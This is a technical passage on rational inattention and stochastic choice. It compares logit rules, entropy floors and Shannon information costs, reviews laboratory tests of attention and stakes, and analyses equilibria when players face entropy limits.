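Both sums run over the states. The agent minimises its expected loss plus T × I, where I is the mutual information. Mutual information is zero when the agent behaves the same way in every state.

This looks like a control-cost problem in each state, except that the reference distribution p̄ depends on the agent's own choices. To separate the two, suppose that the agent measures its departures from some other distribution q. Expanding the logarithms gives

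Σ π(s) KL(p(s)‖q) = I + KL(p̄‖q)

The left side is smallest, and equal to I, when q = p̄. The agent can therefore minimise over p and q together, with Σ π(s) KL(p(s)‖q) as its cost. For any fixed q, each state is an ordinary fixed-temperature problem with the solution

pᵢ(s) = qᵢ exp(−βℓᵢ(s))/Z_q(s)

The best q is then the agent's average behaviour under this rule. Matějka and McKay call the rule a logit rule with action weights qᵢ, which reflect the agent's beliefs before it learned anything. The reference distribution is part of the solution here, whereas a habit or a default supplied it in the earlier problems.

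To find q, one substitutes the formula back into the objective, which leaves the problem of maximising

Σ π(s) ln Σ qᵢ exp(−βℓᵢ(s))

over all distributions q. An alternative is to start from any q that includes every option, compute the logit probabilities, average them over the states to get a new q, and repeat. Information theorists know this procedure as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

The plain logit rule holds when all the options look alike beforehand. Suppose that each day one of the commuter's three routes has a loss of 0, another 1 and the third 2, with all six orders equally likely. By symmetry q is uniform. At T = 0.754 the commuter takes the day's quickest route with probability 0.749 and learns 0.405 nats (0.585 bits) a day. An entropy floor of one bit allows the same amount of relative entropy, so the two problems have the same expected loss of 0.304 minutes.

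When the options don't look alike, the weights can change behaviour greatly. Suppose a main road is one minute quicker than a detour on 80% of days and one minute slower on the other 20%.

| Price of information T (minutes per nat) | Detour's share of all days | Detour's share of days when it is quicker | Same days, plain logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18.9% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| 0.50 | 10.6% | 46.7% | 88.1% |
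| 0.754 | 0% | 0% | 79.0% |

Once T exceeds 1/ln 4 ≈ 0.721, the commuter stops checking the traffic and always takes the main road. Unlike an agent with a binding entropy floor, a rationally inattentive agent may never choose an option that is sometimes the best.

*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets the effort required per unit of information vary with the characteristics of a market, since well-organised information is easier to interpret.

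### The value of information

The same problem can be written using Stratonovich's value of information, V(I), which is the largest reduction in expected loss that an agent can achieve with mutual information of at most I, compared with acting on its prior beliefs alone. A rationally inattentive agent chooses I to maximise V(I) − T × I, so it keeps learning until the slope of V falls to T. Sims's 2003 version instead fixes a limit on information, as Stratonovich did, and T is then the Lagrange multiplier on that limit.

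For the commuter with three routes in an unknown order, 0.405 nats of information are worth 0.696 minutes a day. Always taking the quickest route is worth one minute a day and requires ln 3 = 1.099 nats. This is less than the entropy of the routes' order, ln 6 = 1.792 nats, because the commuter only has to know which route is quickest, not how the other two compare.

The slope of V at zero information explains why the other commuter ignores the detour. When all three routes look alike, the slope is infinite, so the commuter acquires at least a little information however large the penalty per nat. When the main road is the favourite, a small amount of information rarely changes the decision, so the slope is only 0.721 minutes per nat. If the penalty is higher than that, the information isn't worth acquiring.

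### Arbitrary choice sets

Matějka and McKay's derivation assumes a finite list of options. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) extends the weighted logit rule to much more general sets, including a continuum of departure times. Engh splits the problem in two. The inner problem fixes the overall frequency of each action and finds the best way to match actions to states, and the outer problem chooses the frequencies. The inner problem always has a unique solution. It was already known as the Schrödinger bridge problem in optimal transport, the study of how to match one distribution to another with the smallest expected loss.

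The outer problem has a solution if the set of actions is compact (closed and bounded, if the actions are times on a line) and utility is continuous and bounded above. At the best frequencies, shifting a little probability to an unused action can't improve the result, and shifting a little between actions already in use has no first-order effect. Engh concludes that economists may safely approximate a continuous choice by a fine grid.

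The solution can still differ greatly from the smooth densities that an entropy floor produces. Costain and colleagues review results showing that a rationally inattentive agent with a continuum of actions often uses only a few separate ones. A commuter who could leave at any moment, for example, might use only two or three departure times. The actions are normally distributed, however, in the familiar case where loss is squared, states are normally distributed and actions can take any real value.

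### Two buses of different colours

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the logit rule in 1959 from an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The axiom requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever other options are available. The Gibbs formula satisfies it because Z cancels from the ratio. The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 that the axiom fails when two options are nearly the same.

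For example, suppose a traveller finds the car and the bus equally good and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses red and the other half blue, but the traveller doesn't care about colour. If an economist lists the two colours as separate options, the logit rule gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the car's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

| Model | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
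|---|---|---|---|
| Logit rule | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Nested logit with parameter 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| Control costs with reference 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Rational inattention | 0.500 | any share of the other half | the rest |

In a random-utility model, the fault comes from assuming that the noise is independent across options. A traveller in the mood for a red bus is surely also in the mood for a blue one. Nested logit, a common remedy, lets the noise be correlated within groups of similar options. A parameter ζ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the correlation, with 1 meaning independence. Two equally good buses then have a combined probability of 2^ζ/(1 + 2^ζ), which approaches one half as ζ approaches zero. However, the economist has to choose the groups.

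Control costs give a sensible answer if the reference distribution splits the bus's half between the two colours, but the theory gives no reason for that split. With a uniform reference, the car's share again falls to a third. The random-utility and control-cost models also differ in how the second colour affects the traveller's utility. Under random utility with independent noise, it raises average perceived utility by T ln 1.5, because it adds another chance of favourable noise. Mattsson and Weibull's approach adjusts for the number of options, so in this example a control-cost model with a uniform reference gives the traveller the same utility before and after the painting.

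Rational inattention needs no adjustment. The two buses have the same loss in every state, so the sum that determines q depends only on their combined weight. The best combined weight is the one the single bus had before, and the car keeps its weight of 1/2. This requires the traveller to know in advance that the buses are the same. If the car, red bus and blue bus all look alike beforehand and happen to be equally good one day, the traveller chooses each with probability 1/3, having had no reason to treat the buses as one option.

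Matějka and McKay also consider buses that are similar but not identical. A train has a certain payoff of 0.5, while each bus has a payoff of 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal probability. If the two buses are always fast or slow together, the traveller takes the train half the time. If their speeds are independent, a traveller who knew both speeds would take the train 25% of the time, when both buses are slow. With a penalty of 0.4 per nat of information, the traveller takes it only 15% of the time. If the correlation between the buses is below about −0.31, the traveller never takes the train, even though it is still the best choice about 17% of the time at that correlation, because attention is better used to find out which bus is fast.

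In their model, adding an option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose that a single bus has a payoff of 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, the train has a payoff of 0.5, and information again costs 0.4 per nat. The traveller learns nothing and always takes the train. If a taxi is added with a payoff of 1 when the bus is slow and −1 when it is fast, the traveller finds it worthwhile to learn about the bus, and takes the bus 21% of the time. This can't happen in a random-utility model, because a new option can only take probability from the existing ones.

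### Why the cost should be Shannon's entropy

Control costs and rational inattention lead to the logit rule only because their cost functions are based on Shannon's entropy. The usual argument for using entropy relies on some form of additivity. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, start from an agent's choice probabilities and ask what utilities could correspond to them. They require utilities to be real numbers, add up across the parts of a joint event, and be higher for more probable events.

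These requirements make utility a logarithmic function of probability. If an event consists of n steps, each with probability p given the steps before it, the whole event has probability pⁿ. Its utility, apart from a constant, must be n times that of a single step. The function f that turns probability into utility must therefore satisfy f(pⁿ) = n f(p), and the only increasing functions that do so are positive multiples of the logarithm. Solving for p gives the Gibbs distribution, with the multiple as its temperature.

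The proof is sound, but it defines utility through behaviour. A commuter's loss is a number of minutes, which anyone can measure without watching the commuter choose. The axioms imply that if choices reveal an additive utility in this way, the conversion from probability to utility must be logarithmic. They do not establish that the probability of choosing a route falls exponentially with the number of minutes.

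Rommeswinkel (2025) derives entropy from the standard axioms of expected utility, changing only the objects of choice. Ordinarily, tossing a coin between two identical outcomes counts as the same as receiving that outcome. Rommeswinkel drops this assumption, so randomising can have a value of its own, and finds that the axioms then imply that this value is an entropy. An agent that maximises expected utility plus T times Shannon's entropy follows the logit rule. But the result also allows Tsallis entropy, which uses powers of the probabilities instead of logarithms, so it does not single out Shannon's.

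Polson and Zantedeschi give a third argument in *Rational Inattention* (2025). In their model, the agent reports probabilities for the possible states and receives a score once the true state is known. The score must reward honesty and depend only on the probability given to the true state. With three or more states, the logarithm of that probability is the only such score, up to scale and a constant. The average improvement in the score from learning is then the mutual information.

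This is a good reason to measure learning by mutual information, but it doesn't explain why learning would reduce the agent's utility. In their introduction, Polson and Zantedeschi add a multiple of the improvement to the agent's utility and call the result identical to the objective of rational inattention. But rational inattention subtracts mutual information, so the signs are opposite. An agent with a bonus for accurate forecasts would want to learn as much as possible. Their formal model avoids this problem by limiting mutual information directly, but that limit is again an assumption.

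Mutual information also does not depend on how similar the states are. By this measure, learning whether a trip will take 20 or 21 minutes is as hard as learning whether it will take 20 or 60, if the probabilities are the same. This may be reasonable for someone reading a timetable, but not for someone judging the length of a queue by eye, because close cases are harder to tell apart.

### Other costs and other choice rules

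Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show how to match a cost function to almost any random-utility model. They replace Shannon's entropy with a generalised entropy, equal to the average noise in the chosen option. Gumbel noise gives Shannon's entropy, apart from a constant, and correlated noise gives other functions. For nested logit with T = 1 and the same ζ in every group, the generalised entropy is

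−ζ Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − (1 − ζ) Σ pᵢ ln Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the total probability of the group that contains option i. Fosgerau and colleagues interpret the second term as information that similar options share. A shopper who inspects one vegetable also learns something about the freshness of the others.

In one simulation, an agent chooses among five options whose values are independent and equally distributed, with three options in one group and two in the other. Under Shannon's entropy, each option is chosen 20% of the time on average, and the agent finds the best one 28% of the time. With ζ = 0.5, each option in the larger group is chosen 22% of the time and each in the smaller group 17%, and the agent finds the best one 35% of the time. The agent is more accurate because setting ζ to 0.5 halves the cost of distinguishing options within a group, so the improvement doesn't mean that the nested cost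 describes a better way of thinking.

Their equivalence holds for one set of options and one prior at a time, so it is consistent with Matějka and McKay's finding that no random-utility model can explain why adding a taxi makes the bus more popular. The matching random-utility model shifts each option's utility by an amount that depends on the action weights, and these weights change when the taxi is added.

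A different way to generalise the cost is to replace relative entropy with an f-divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For every option in use, the first-order condition becomes

f′(pᵢ/qᵢ) = (c − ℓᵢ)/T

with the constant c chosen so that the probabilities add to one. Taking f(x) = x ln x gives relative entropy and the logit rule. The table compares it with two other choices of f for the commuter, with a uniform reference and with T set in each case so that the quickest route has the same probability.

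| f(x) | How probability depends on loss | Probabilities of the routes with losses 0, 1 and 2 | Days in 250 on the slowest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ln x | Exponential | 0.749, 0.199, 0.053 | 13 |
| −ln x | Inverse of the loss plus a constant | 0.749, 0.161, 0.090 | 23 |
| (x − 1)²/2 | Straight line, cut off at zero | 0.749, 0.251, 0 | 0 |

All three penalise departures from the uniform distribution and make quicker routes more likely, but they differ in how often the commuter makes the worst choice. The logarithmic penalty in the second row swaps the two distributions in relative entropy, and Fosgerau and colleagues point out that it lies outside their class of generalised entropies. The quadratic penalty in the third row lets the agent rule out a bad option completely.

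The alternatives also lose the additivity that motivated Shannon's entropy. Suppose the commuter also chooses a café near work, and the loss is the total number of minutes lost on the road and in the queue. At a fixed temperature, and with a uniform reference over all pairs of route and café, the logit rule makes the two choices independent, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Under the quadratic penalty, the choice of café generally depends on the choice of route, even though neither affects the loss from the other. An experimenter could check whether people make such unrelated choices independently.

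Observers can test the weighted logit rule without knowing the agent's losses or beliefs. Matějka and McKay show that, when the agent uses at least three actions, the rule is equivalent to two conditions. First, if two states differ only in the consequence of one action, the ratio between the probabilities of any two other actions must be the same in both states. Second, if two actions lead to the same consequence, the ratio between their probabilities must not depend on what that consequence is. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) develops a test for a broad class of smooth cost functions. Under its conditions, an agent's choices from the full set of options, together with a known cost of learning, determine its choices from every smaller set. Choice data can therefore refute a proposed cost function, and laboratory experiments have begun to collect such data.

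## Fixed entropy or fixed temperature when the stakes rise

An agent with a fixed entropy floor and an agent with a fixed temperature respond differently when the stakes change. Suppose every delay on the commuter's routes becomes ten times as long, so the losses are 0, 10 and 20 minutes.

With an entropy floor of one bit, multiplying every loss by ten leaves the probabilities at 0.749, 0.199 and 0.053. The expected loss of every distribution rises tenfold, so their ranking doesn't change, and neither does the set that meets the floor. The minimum expected loss rises from 0.304 to 3.04 minutes, β falls from 1.326 to 0.133, and the marginal increase in expected loss per nat of entropy, 1/β, rises from 0.754 to 7.54 minutes.

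With a fixed temperature, β stays at 1.326, and the probability of the middle route falls to about e^(−13.26), or 1.7 in a million. A commuter who works 250 days a year would take that route about once in 2,300 years.

| Losses | Probabilities at fixed temperature | Entropy (bits) | Expected loss at fixed temperature | Expected loss at fixed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.562, 0.289, 0.149 | 1.39 | 0.294 | 0.152 |
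| 0, 1, 2 | 0.749, 0.199, 0.053 | 1.00 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.930, 0.066, 0.005 | 0.39 | 0.150 | 0.608 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 1.52 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 3.04 |

At fixed temperature, doubling the original losses halves the expected loss, because mistakes become rarer faster than they become worse.

When only one loss changes, one agent can even take the quickest route more often while the other takes it less. Suppose the slowest route now takes ten minutes longer than the quickest, while the middle route still takes one minute longer. At fixed temperature, the commuter almost never takes the slowest route, and the quickest route's share rises from 0.749 to 0.790. At one bit of entropy, the best probabilities become 0.615 for the quickest route, 0.380 for the middle and 0.005 for the slowest. The slowest route now adds too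 much loss for the entropy it provides, so the commuter has to use the middle route more to keep the entropy at one bit, and the quickest route's share falls.

### The two-option case

With two options, an entropy floor below one bit fixes the probabilities. If the losses are 0 and Δ and the floor is half a bit (0.347 nats), the worse option has a probability of 0.11, because a smaller probability would give too little entropy and a larger one would raise the expected loss. Changing Δ changes β, which is 2.09/Δ, but not the probabilities.

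| Gap Δ (minutes) | Worse option's probability, half-bit floor | Worse option's probability, β fixed at 2.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.448 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.260 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |

When the gap is zero, any probability between 0.11 and 0.89 is optimal. An option's probability therefore jumps from 0.89 to 0.11 as its loss rises above the other's, whereas under the logit rule with a fixed β it falls smoothly through one half.

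The jump is implausible for people who have to judge the losses themselves, since they would often mistake which of two nearly equal options was better. But a smaller gap between the losses can make a choice harder as well as lower its stakes. Experimenters can separate the two effects by keeping the question the same and changing only the reward for a right answer.

### Why noisy responses depend on the stakes

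In a quantal response equilibrium, each player knows the probabilities of the other players' actions but responds to them noisily, taking better actions more often. The usual version applies the logit rule to expected payoffs, with β written as λ. In *Stochastic Equilibria*, Friedman (2022) proves that no quantal response model can be invariant to both rescaling all payoffs and adding a constant to them.

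The proof for two actions needs only one assumption about behaviour, called responsiveness, which says that raising an action's payoff while the others stay the same raises its probability. Suppose the payoffs are 2 and 1, and adding a constant to both has no effect on behaviour. Multiplying both by ten gives 20 and 10, and subtracting 9 from each gives the equivalent payoffs 11 and 1. Scaling up therefore has the same effect as raising the better action's payoff from 2 to 11, so that action becomes more likely.

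A rule can ignore scale instead, but then adding a constant to every payoff changes its choices. In the Luce model, probabilities are proportional to a power of the payoffs, which must be positive. Payoffs of 2 and 1 lead to the same choices as 20 and 10, but adding 9 to each gives 11 and 10 and moves the probabilities towards one half. Making the scale effect very weak does not solve the problem. Friedman shows that if a rule ignores added constants and hardly reacts to scale, it hardly reacts to differences in payoff either, so its choices are close to uniformly random.

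The entropy floor leads to a rule that doesn't change when all the losses are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, so it must break one of the assumptions. It breaks responsiveness, since in the two-option case improving the better option doesn't make that option more likely. The same happens with losses of 0, 1 and 1, where improving the best option has the same effect as multiplying all the losses. The rule also breaks continuity, because its probabilities jump at a tie.

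Friedman proposes an alternative to an entropy floor as an explanation for players who ignore the stakes. In this model, players act randomly only because their beliefs about what their opponents will do are random, and they always choose the best action given those beliefs. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by four doesn't change which action is best under any given belief, so it doesn't change behaviour either.

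### Games at higher stakes

In an experiment published in 2000, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested how the size of payoffs affects play. Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins if the outcome is Up–Left or Down–Right, and Column wins otherwise. The loser gets nothing. Compared with game A, game B multiplies Column's payoffs by four, game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four, and game D lowers Row's larger payoff from 9 to 4. Each subject played a game 50 times.

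| Game | Row's payoffs for Up–Left and Down–Right | Column's payoff for winning | Share of Up | Share of Left | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 1 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.241 | 5.41 |
| B | 9 and 1 | 4 | 0.630 | 0.244 | 0.76 |
| C | 36 and 4 | 4 | 0.594 | 0.257 | 2.01 |
| D | 4 and 1 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.328 | 7.30 |

The first three games differ only in scale, and play in them was very similar. The original paper reports an "apparent absence of payoff magnitude effects". Friedman, who reanalysed the data and estimated the values of λ in the table, found no significant difference between any two of these games, with p-values from 0.38 to 0.95. Whatever the value of λ, logit equilibrium predicts the direction of five differences in play among games A, B and C. Only one difference was in the predicted direction, and it was far from significant.

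If players had a fixed temperature, a single λ should fit all four games. The best single value is 4.50, but a statistical test strongly rejects it (p < 0.001). If the stakes had no effect, λ in game C should be a quarter of its value in game A, or about 1.35. The estimate for game C is 2.01, which lies between 1.35 and game A's value but is closer to 1.35. The ratio between the two games' estimates is not very reliable, because the fitted model predicts that Column plays Left 11% of the time in both games, less than half the actual share.

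The experiment is better evidence against an effect as large as logit predicts than for no effect. At λ = 4.50, logit predicts that the share of Up will fall from 0.72 in game A to 0.56 in game C. The actual fall was 0.049, with a standard error of about 0.055, so the data are compatible with no fall and also with a fall of 0.10.

Risk aversion could explain part of the result. If players value extra money less as their winnings grow, multiplying the payoffs by four multiplies the differences in utility by less than four. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey added risk aversion to the logit model in 2003 for this reason. Friedman finds that adding risk aversion greatly narrows the gap in fit between logit equilibrium and the model of random beliefs, which still fits better.

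Other games give mixed results. The studies Friedman reviews found no scale effects in betting games, public goods games and some larger games without dominant actions. They did find effects in ultimatum games, where one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts or rejects it, and in centipede games, where players take turns deciding whether to end the game. Friedman's impression is that effects are usually small unless the change of scale is very large and players have to reason through several steps.

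The trust game of Goeree and Holt (2001) comes closer to the two-option case. The second player makes the final move and knows both payoffs, so beliefs about the opponent play no part. This player chooses between 70 and 10 in one version and between 70 and 68 in the other. Second players took the lower payoff more often when it was only 2 below the higher one, as logit predicts. A half-bit entropy floor would give the same error rate in both versions. But choosing the lower payoff also reduced the first player's payoff from 90 to 20. A second player who disliked earning less than the first might give up 2 to avoid it but not 60, so the difference between the versions may not be due to errors alone.

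### Larger prizes in perceptual tasks

In perceptual experiments, the subject doesn't know which answer is right and has to find out by looking, so the relevant limit is on the mutual information between the answers and the truth rather than on the entropy of the answers. Entropy alone shows little about attention, because when the two answers are equally often correct, someone who guesses by tossing a fair coin and someone who is always right both have an entropy of one bit.

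Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed subjects 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, and asked which. A right answer gave a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. There was no time limit, so subjects could have counted the balls. Because only the chance of winning varied and not the prize, expected utility was proportional to that chance, which removes risk aversion as an explanation.

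Each of the 52 subjects answered 50 questions at every prize level. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the pooled answers, from which one can compute both quantities.

| Chance of winning for a right answer | Accuracy | Entropy of the answers (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 0.683 | 0.060 |
| 40% | 71% | 0.688 | 0.092 |
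| 70% | 72% | 0.686 | 0.102 |
| 95% | 75% | 0.691 | 0.131 |

Mutual information roughly doubled as the prize rose, while the entropy of the answers hardly changed. A researcher who recorded only how often people gave each answer would have missed the effect.

Subjects paid more attention when the prize was larger, but the increase was far smaller than a fixed temperature implies. With two equally likely states, a fixed temperature makes the log odds of a right answer proportional to the prize. An accuracy of 67% at the 5% prize would then imply 99.6% at the 40% prize, but subjects reached only 71%. Starting from the largest prize works no better, since an accuracy of 75% there would imply 51% at the smallest prize, hardly better than guessing.

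Pooling subjects can exaggerate this failure, because if some find the task easy and others hard, average accuracy changes more slowly with the prize than a typical person's does. But an earlier version, Dean and Neligh (2018), reports that individual subjects also typically respond less strongly than Shannon costs predict. Caplin and Dean had found the same weak response in unpublished working papers, but these aren't separate confirmation, because Dean and Neligh's paper incorporated the parts the two projects had in common.

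The subjects' behaviour does fit a looser version of rational inattention, in which learning has some cost but not necessarily Shannon's. This version requires that people make the best use of what they learn and that they could not increase their total winnings by swapping their attention between prize levels. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of these conditions for 81% of subjects. In another experiment, adding an option made subjects choose an existing one more often. Matějka and McKay's taxi example predicts this effect, which random-utility models rule out.

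Shannon's cost implies that similar states are no harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones. A further experiment contradicted this prediction too, as subjects were better at distinguishing 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50.

### The No Improving Switches test

Rejecting a fixed temperature doesn't establish a fixed limit on information. Caplin and colleagues developed a test for such a limit that doesn't depend on how one measures information. It assumes only that a person has the same set of possible ways to learn in every problem and picks the one with the highest expected payoff. A fixed limit on mutual information could define that set, as could a limit on channel capacity, the most information a person's perception could transmit under any prior.

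The condition, called No Improving Switches, compares two problems i and j:

payoff earned in problem i ≥ payoff available in problem i by learning as in problem j

The right side allows the person to change how they act on what they learn. If the condition fails, the person could have done better in problem i by learning the way they did in problem j. The same comparison within a single problem checks whether they act sensibly on what they know. Caplin and colleagues prove that choices satisfy the condition for every pair of problems exactly when some fixed set of ways to learn could explain those choices.

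When only the prize for a right answer changes, the expected payoff is the prize times the accuracy. Learning as in problem j must not increase accuracy in problem i, and vice versa, so accuracy must be the same at every prize. The fixed-entropy commuter shows the same invariance, because multiplying the payoffs doesn't change the best choice from a fixed set.

With the balls, for instance, subjects earned an average of 3.34 percentage points of winning chance when a right answer was worth 5. They would have earned about 3.55 if they had looked as carefully as they did when it was worth 40. A fixed budget can't explain why they passed up the extra 0.21, but a cost of attention can, because exchanging the two levels of attention would also have lost them about 1.6 points in the problem with the larger prize, more than they would have gained in the other.

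Caplin and colleagues applied the test to five tasks from three studies:

- Dean and Neligh's ball task, and a second task in which subjects judged whether three or four of seven equations were correct.
- A task by Caplin, Csaba, Leahy and Nov (2020), in which subjects saw 24 polygons and judged whether those with seven or nine sides were more common.
- Two tasks by Dewan and Neligh (2020), in which subjects counted between 38 and 42 dots or judged an angle of 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees.

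The table compares the smallest and largest prizes or, for the dots and angles, the lowest and highest quarters of the prizes. The "implied price" is the value of T at which Shannon's cost would produce the pooled accuracy. It would rise in proportion to the prize under a fixed entropy budget and stay constant if T were fixed.

| Task | Rise in prize | Accuracy at smallest and largest prizes | Rise in implied price | Fixed budget rejected? |
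|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball colours | 19 times | 67%, 75% | 12 times | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Equations | 19 times | 83%, 84% | 18 times | No (p = 0.38) |
| Polygons | 32 times | 63%, 68% | 23 times | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Dots | 6.8 times | 48%, 71% | 3.8 times | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Angles | 6.8 times | 45%, 44% | 7.0 times | No (p = 0.54) |

The two tasks that passed did so for different reasons. Subjects solved the equation task well even for the smallest prize, which left little room for improvement, and the experiment had only two prize levels. In the angle task, they were wrong more than half the time, yet larger prizes didn't help. Looking longer at an angle may not correct a mistake the way recounting dots can. Caplin and colleagues suggest that subjects reach their perceptual limit even for small prizes, or that improving further would take more effort than the prizes justify.

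The polygon task supports this explanation. When the numbers of seven-sided and nine-sided shapes differed by six, accuracy rose from 72% at the smallest prize to 80% at the largest. When they differed by only one, accuracy rose from 58% to 59%, although it was higher at some prizes in between. The test still rejects a fixed budget at every level of difficulty. In other work, Caplin, Martin and Marx varied the loss function used to train a machine-learning system that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its predictions also failed the test.

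The test does not rule out a budget that people spread across many choices. The same subjects saw both small and large prizes, so someone with a fixed amount of attention for the session could have saved it for the questions that paid most. If mutual information measures that attention, the best plan has a single multiplier T for all the questions in a session. Accuracy should then respond to prizes as strongly as it would under a fixed temperature, but in the ball task it responded less strongly.

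A shared budget also implies that raising every prize in a session by the same factor has no effect. Dewan and Neligh's study allows a rough check, because 41 subjects played for $10 and another 40 for $20. Average accuracy in counting dots was about 57% for the $10 prize and 61% for the $20 prize. A fixed temperature predicts an increase, but a four-point difference between groups of that size could easily be chance.

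### Between a budget and a price

In the perceptual tasks, behaviour lies between the two formulations, and in most of them it is closer to a fixed budget. One way to describe this is to let the penalty for information grow as a power of mutual information I:

penalty = c × I^γ

With γ = 1, each further nat adds the same penalty. As γ grows, the marginal penalty, cγI^(γ−1), rises more steeply with information I, and with c scaled to match, the penalty approaches a hard limit. In the ball task, information rose by a factor of 2.2 and the implied marginal penalty by a factor of 12, which corresponds to a γ of about 4. Dean and Neligh found that penalties of this type, or ones based on a generalised entropy, fit their data better than Shannon's, once they also allowed some states to be harder to distinguish than others.

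A weak response to prizes could also come from people misjudging their own attention. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, varied the reward for accuracy and asked subjects how much they would pay for an easier task. Subjects offered more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood how hard attention was for them. If people misjudge their attention in this way, a cost function estimated from their choices partly reflects the mistake, and a γ of 4 may exaggerate how quickly the true cost rises.

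The evidence on strategic games is weaker and doesn't bear directly on attention. The No Improving Switches test requires an uncertain state that doesn't depend on what anyone does, such as the number of red balls. In matching-pennies games like those of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, a player is unsure only of the opponent's behaviour, so the test doesn't apply. Play there stayed roughly the same when the stakes changed fourfold, but either a fixed entropy or random beliefs would explain this.

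The perceptual results do not refute an entropy floor on actions either, because errors in those tasks come mainly from not knowing the right answer, whereas the commuter knows every loss and randomises anyway. In a direct test, the experimenter would tell participants the losses in advance and reward them with chances of a fixed prize, with no other player to consider. The experimenter could then make the worst of three options even worse and leave the other two unchanged. Participants should choose the best option less often if they have a fixed entropy floor, and more often if they have a fixed temperature.

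## Games in which players have entropy limits

In a game, the loss from each option depends on what the other players do, so a limit on one player's entropy affects everyone's choices. Standard game theory needs few changes to handle a lower limit on entropy, but an upper limit can leave a game with no equilibrium. Over repeated rounds, a player with limited randomness often does best to randomise in some rounds and play predictably in others.

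### Equilibrium under entropy floors

Suppose each player i chooses a distribution pᵢ over its own options, independently of the others, with an entropy of at least hᵢ. Let ℓᵢ(a) be the expected loss of option a, averaged over the other players' choices. Given those choices, player i faces the commuter's problem, and the best distribution is a Gibbs response:

pᵢ(a) = exp(−βᵢℓᵢ(a))/Zᵢ

Player i's entropy floor determines βᵢ. As in the single-agent problem, the formula can fail when several options tie for best and randomising among them is enough to meet the floor.

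In an equilibrium, no player can lower their expected loss by switching to another distribution that meets their entropy floor. Without floors, this is a Nash equilibrium. In *Information Theory*, Wolpert describes a version in which an outside observer knows the exact entropy of each player's strategy and predicts that each player's expected loss will be as low as that entropy allows.

An equilibrium exists whenever every player's entropy floor is attainable. Each player has a closed, convex set of permitted distributions, which doesn't depend on what the others do. If two distributions are best responses, any mixture of them also meets the floor and has the same expected loss, so the best responses form a convex set. The limit of a sequence of best responses is also a best response, because expected losses change continuously with the probabilities. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore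 guarantees a combination of distributions in which each player's distribution is a best response to the others'.

Any Nash equilibrium that meets the floors remains an equilibrium. If no deviation at all helps a player, no permitted deviation does either.

The game from McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's experiment shows what happens when a floor rules out the Nash equilibrium. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's, where a payoff is the negative of a loss.

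| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability 0.5 and Column plays Left with probability 0.1. Row's distribution has an entropy of one bit and Column's has 0.469 bits, so this is still an equilibrium when each player's entropy must be at least 0.4 bits.

With floors of 0.6 bits, each player must give both options a probability of at least 0.146. Column now has to play Left more than 10% of the time, so Up is strictly better for Row, who plays it with the maximum probability, 0.854. Column's best response is to play Left with the minimum probability, 0.146. Although the players have the same floor, their inverse temperatures are 3.83 for Row and 2.49 for Column.

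| Floor for both players (bits) | Up | Left | Row's expected payoff | Column's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.48 | 0.897 | 0.103 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.854 | 0.146 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.757 | 0.243 | 1.84 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Row's behaviour jumps when the entropy floor passes 0.469 bits, even though Column's behaviour hardly changes. At exactly 0.469 bits, Row is indifferent, and any probability of Up from 0.5 to 0.9 gives an equilibrium. A floor of 0.6 bits leaves both players better off than in the Nash equilibrium. Column gains because Row's play becomes more predictable, and Row gains because Column has to play Left more often. A floor can never help an agent acting alone.

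Floors of 0.94 bits for Row and 0.80 bits for Column would reproduce the average play in the experiment, where Row played Up with frequency 0.643 and Column played Left with frequency 0.241. But two floors can fit almost any two frequencies. With the same floors, play should not have changed when the experimenters lowered Row's larger prize from 9 to 4, because Column's floor still kept Left above its Nash probability, which was now 0.2. Instead, Up fell to 0.550 and Left rose to 0.328, so fixed floors don't explain all of the players' behaviour.

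### Logit equilibrium

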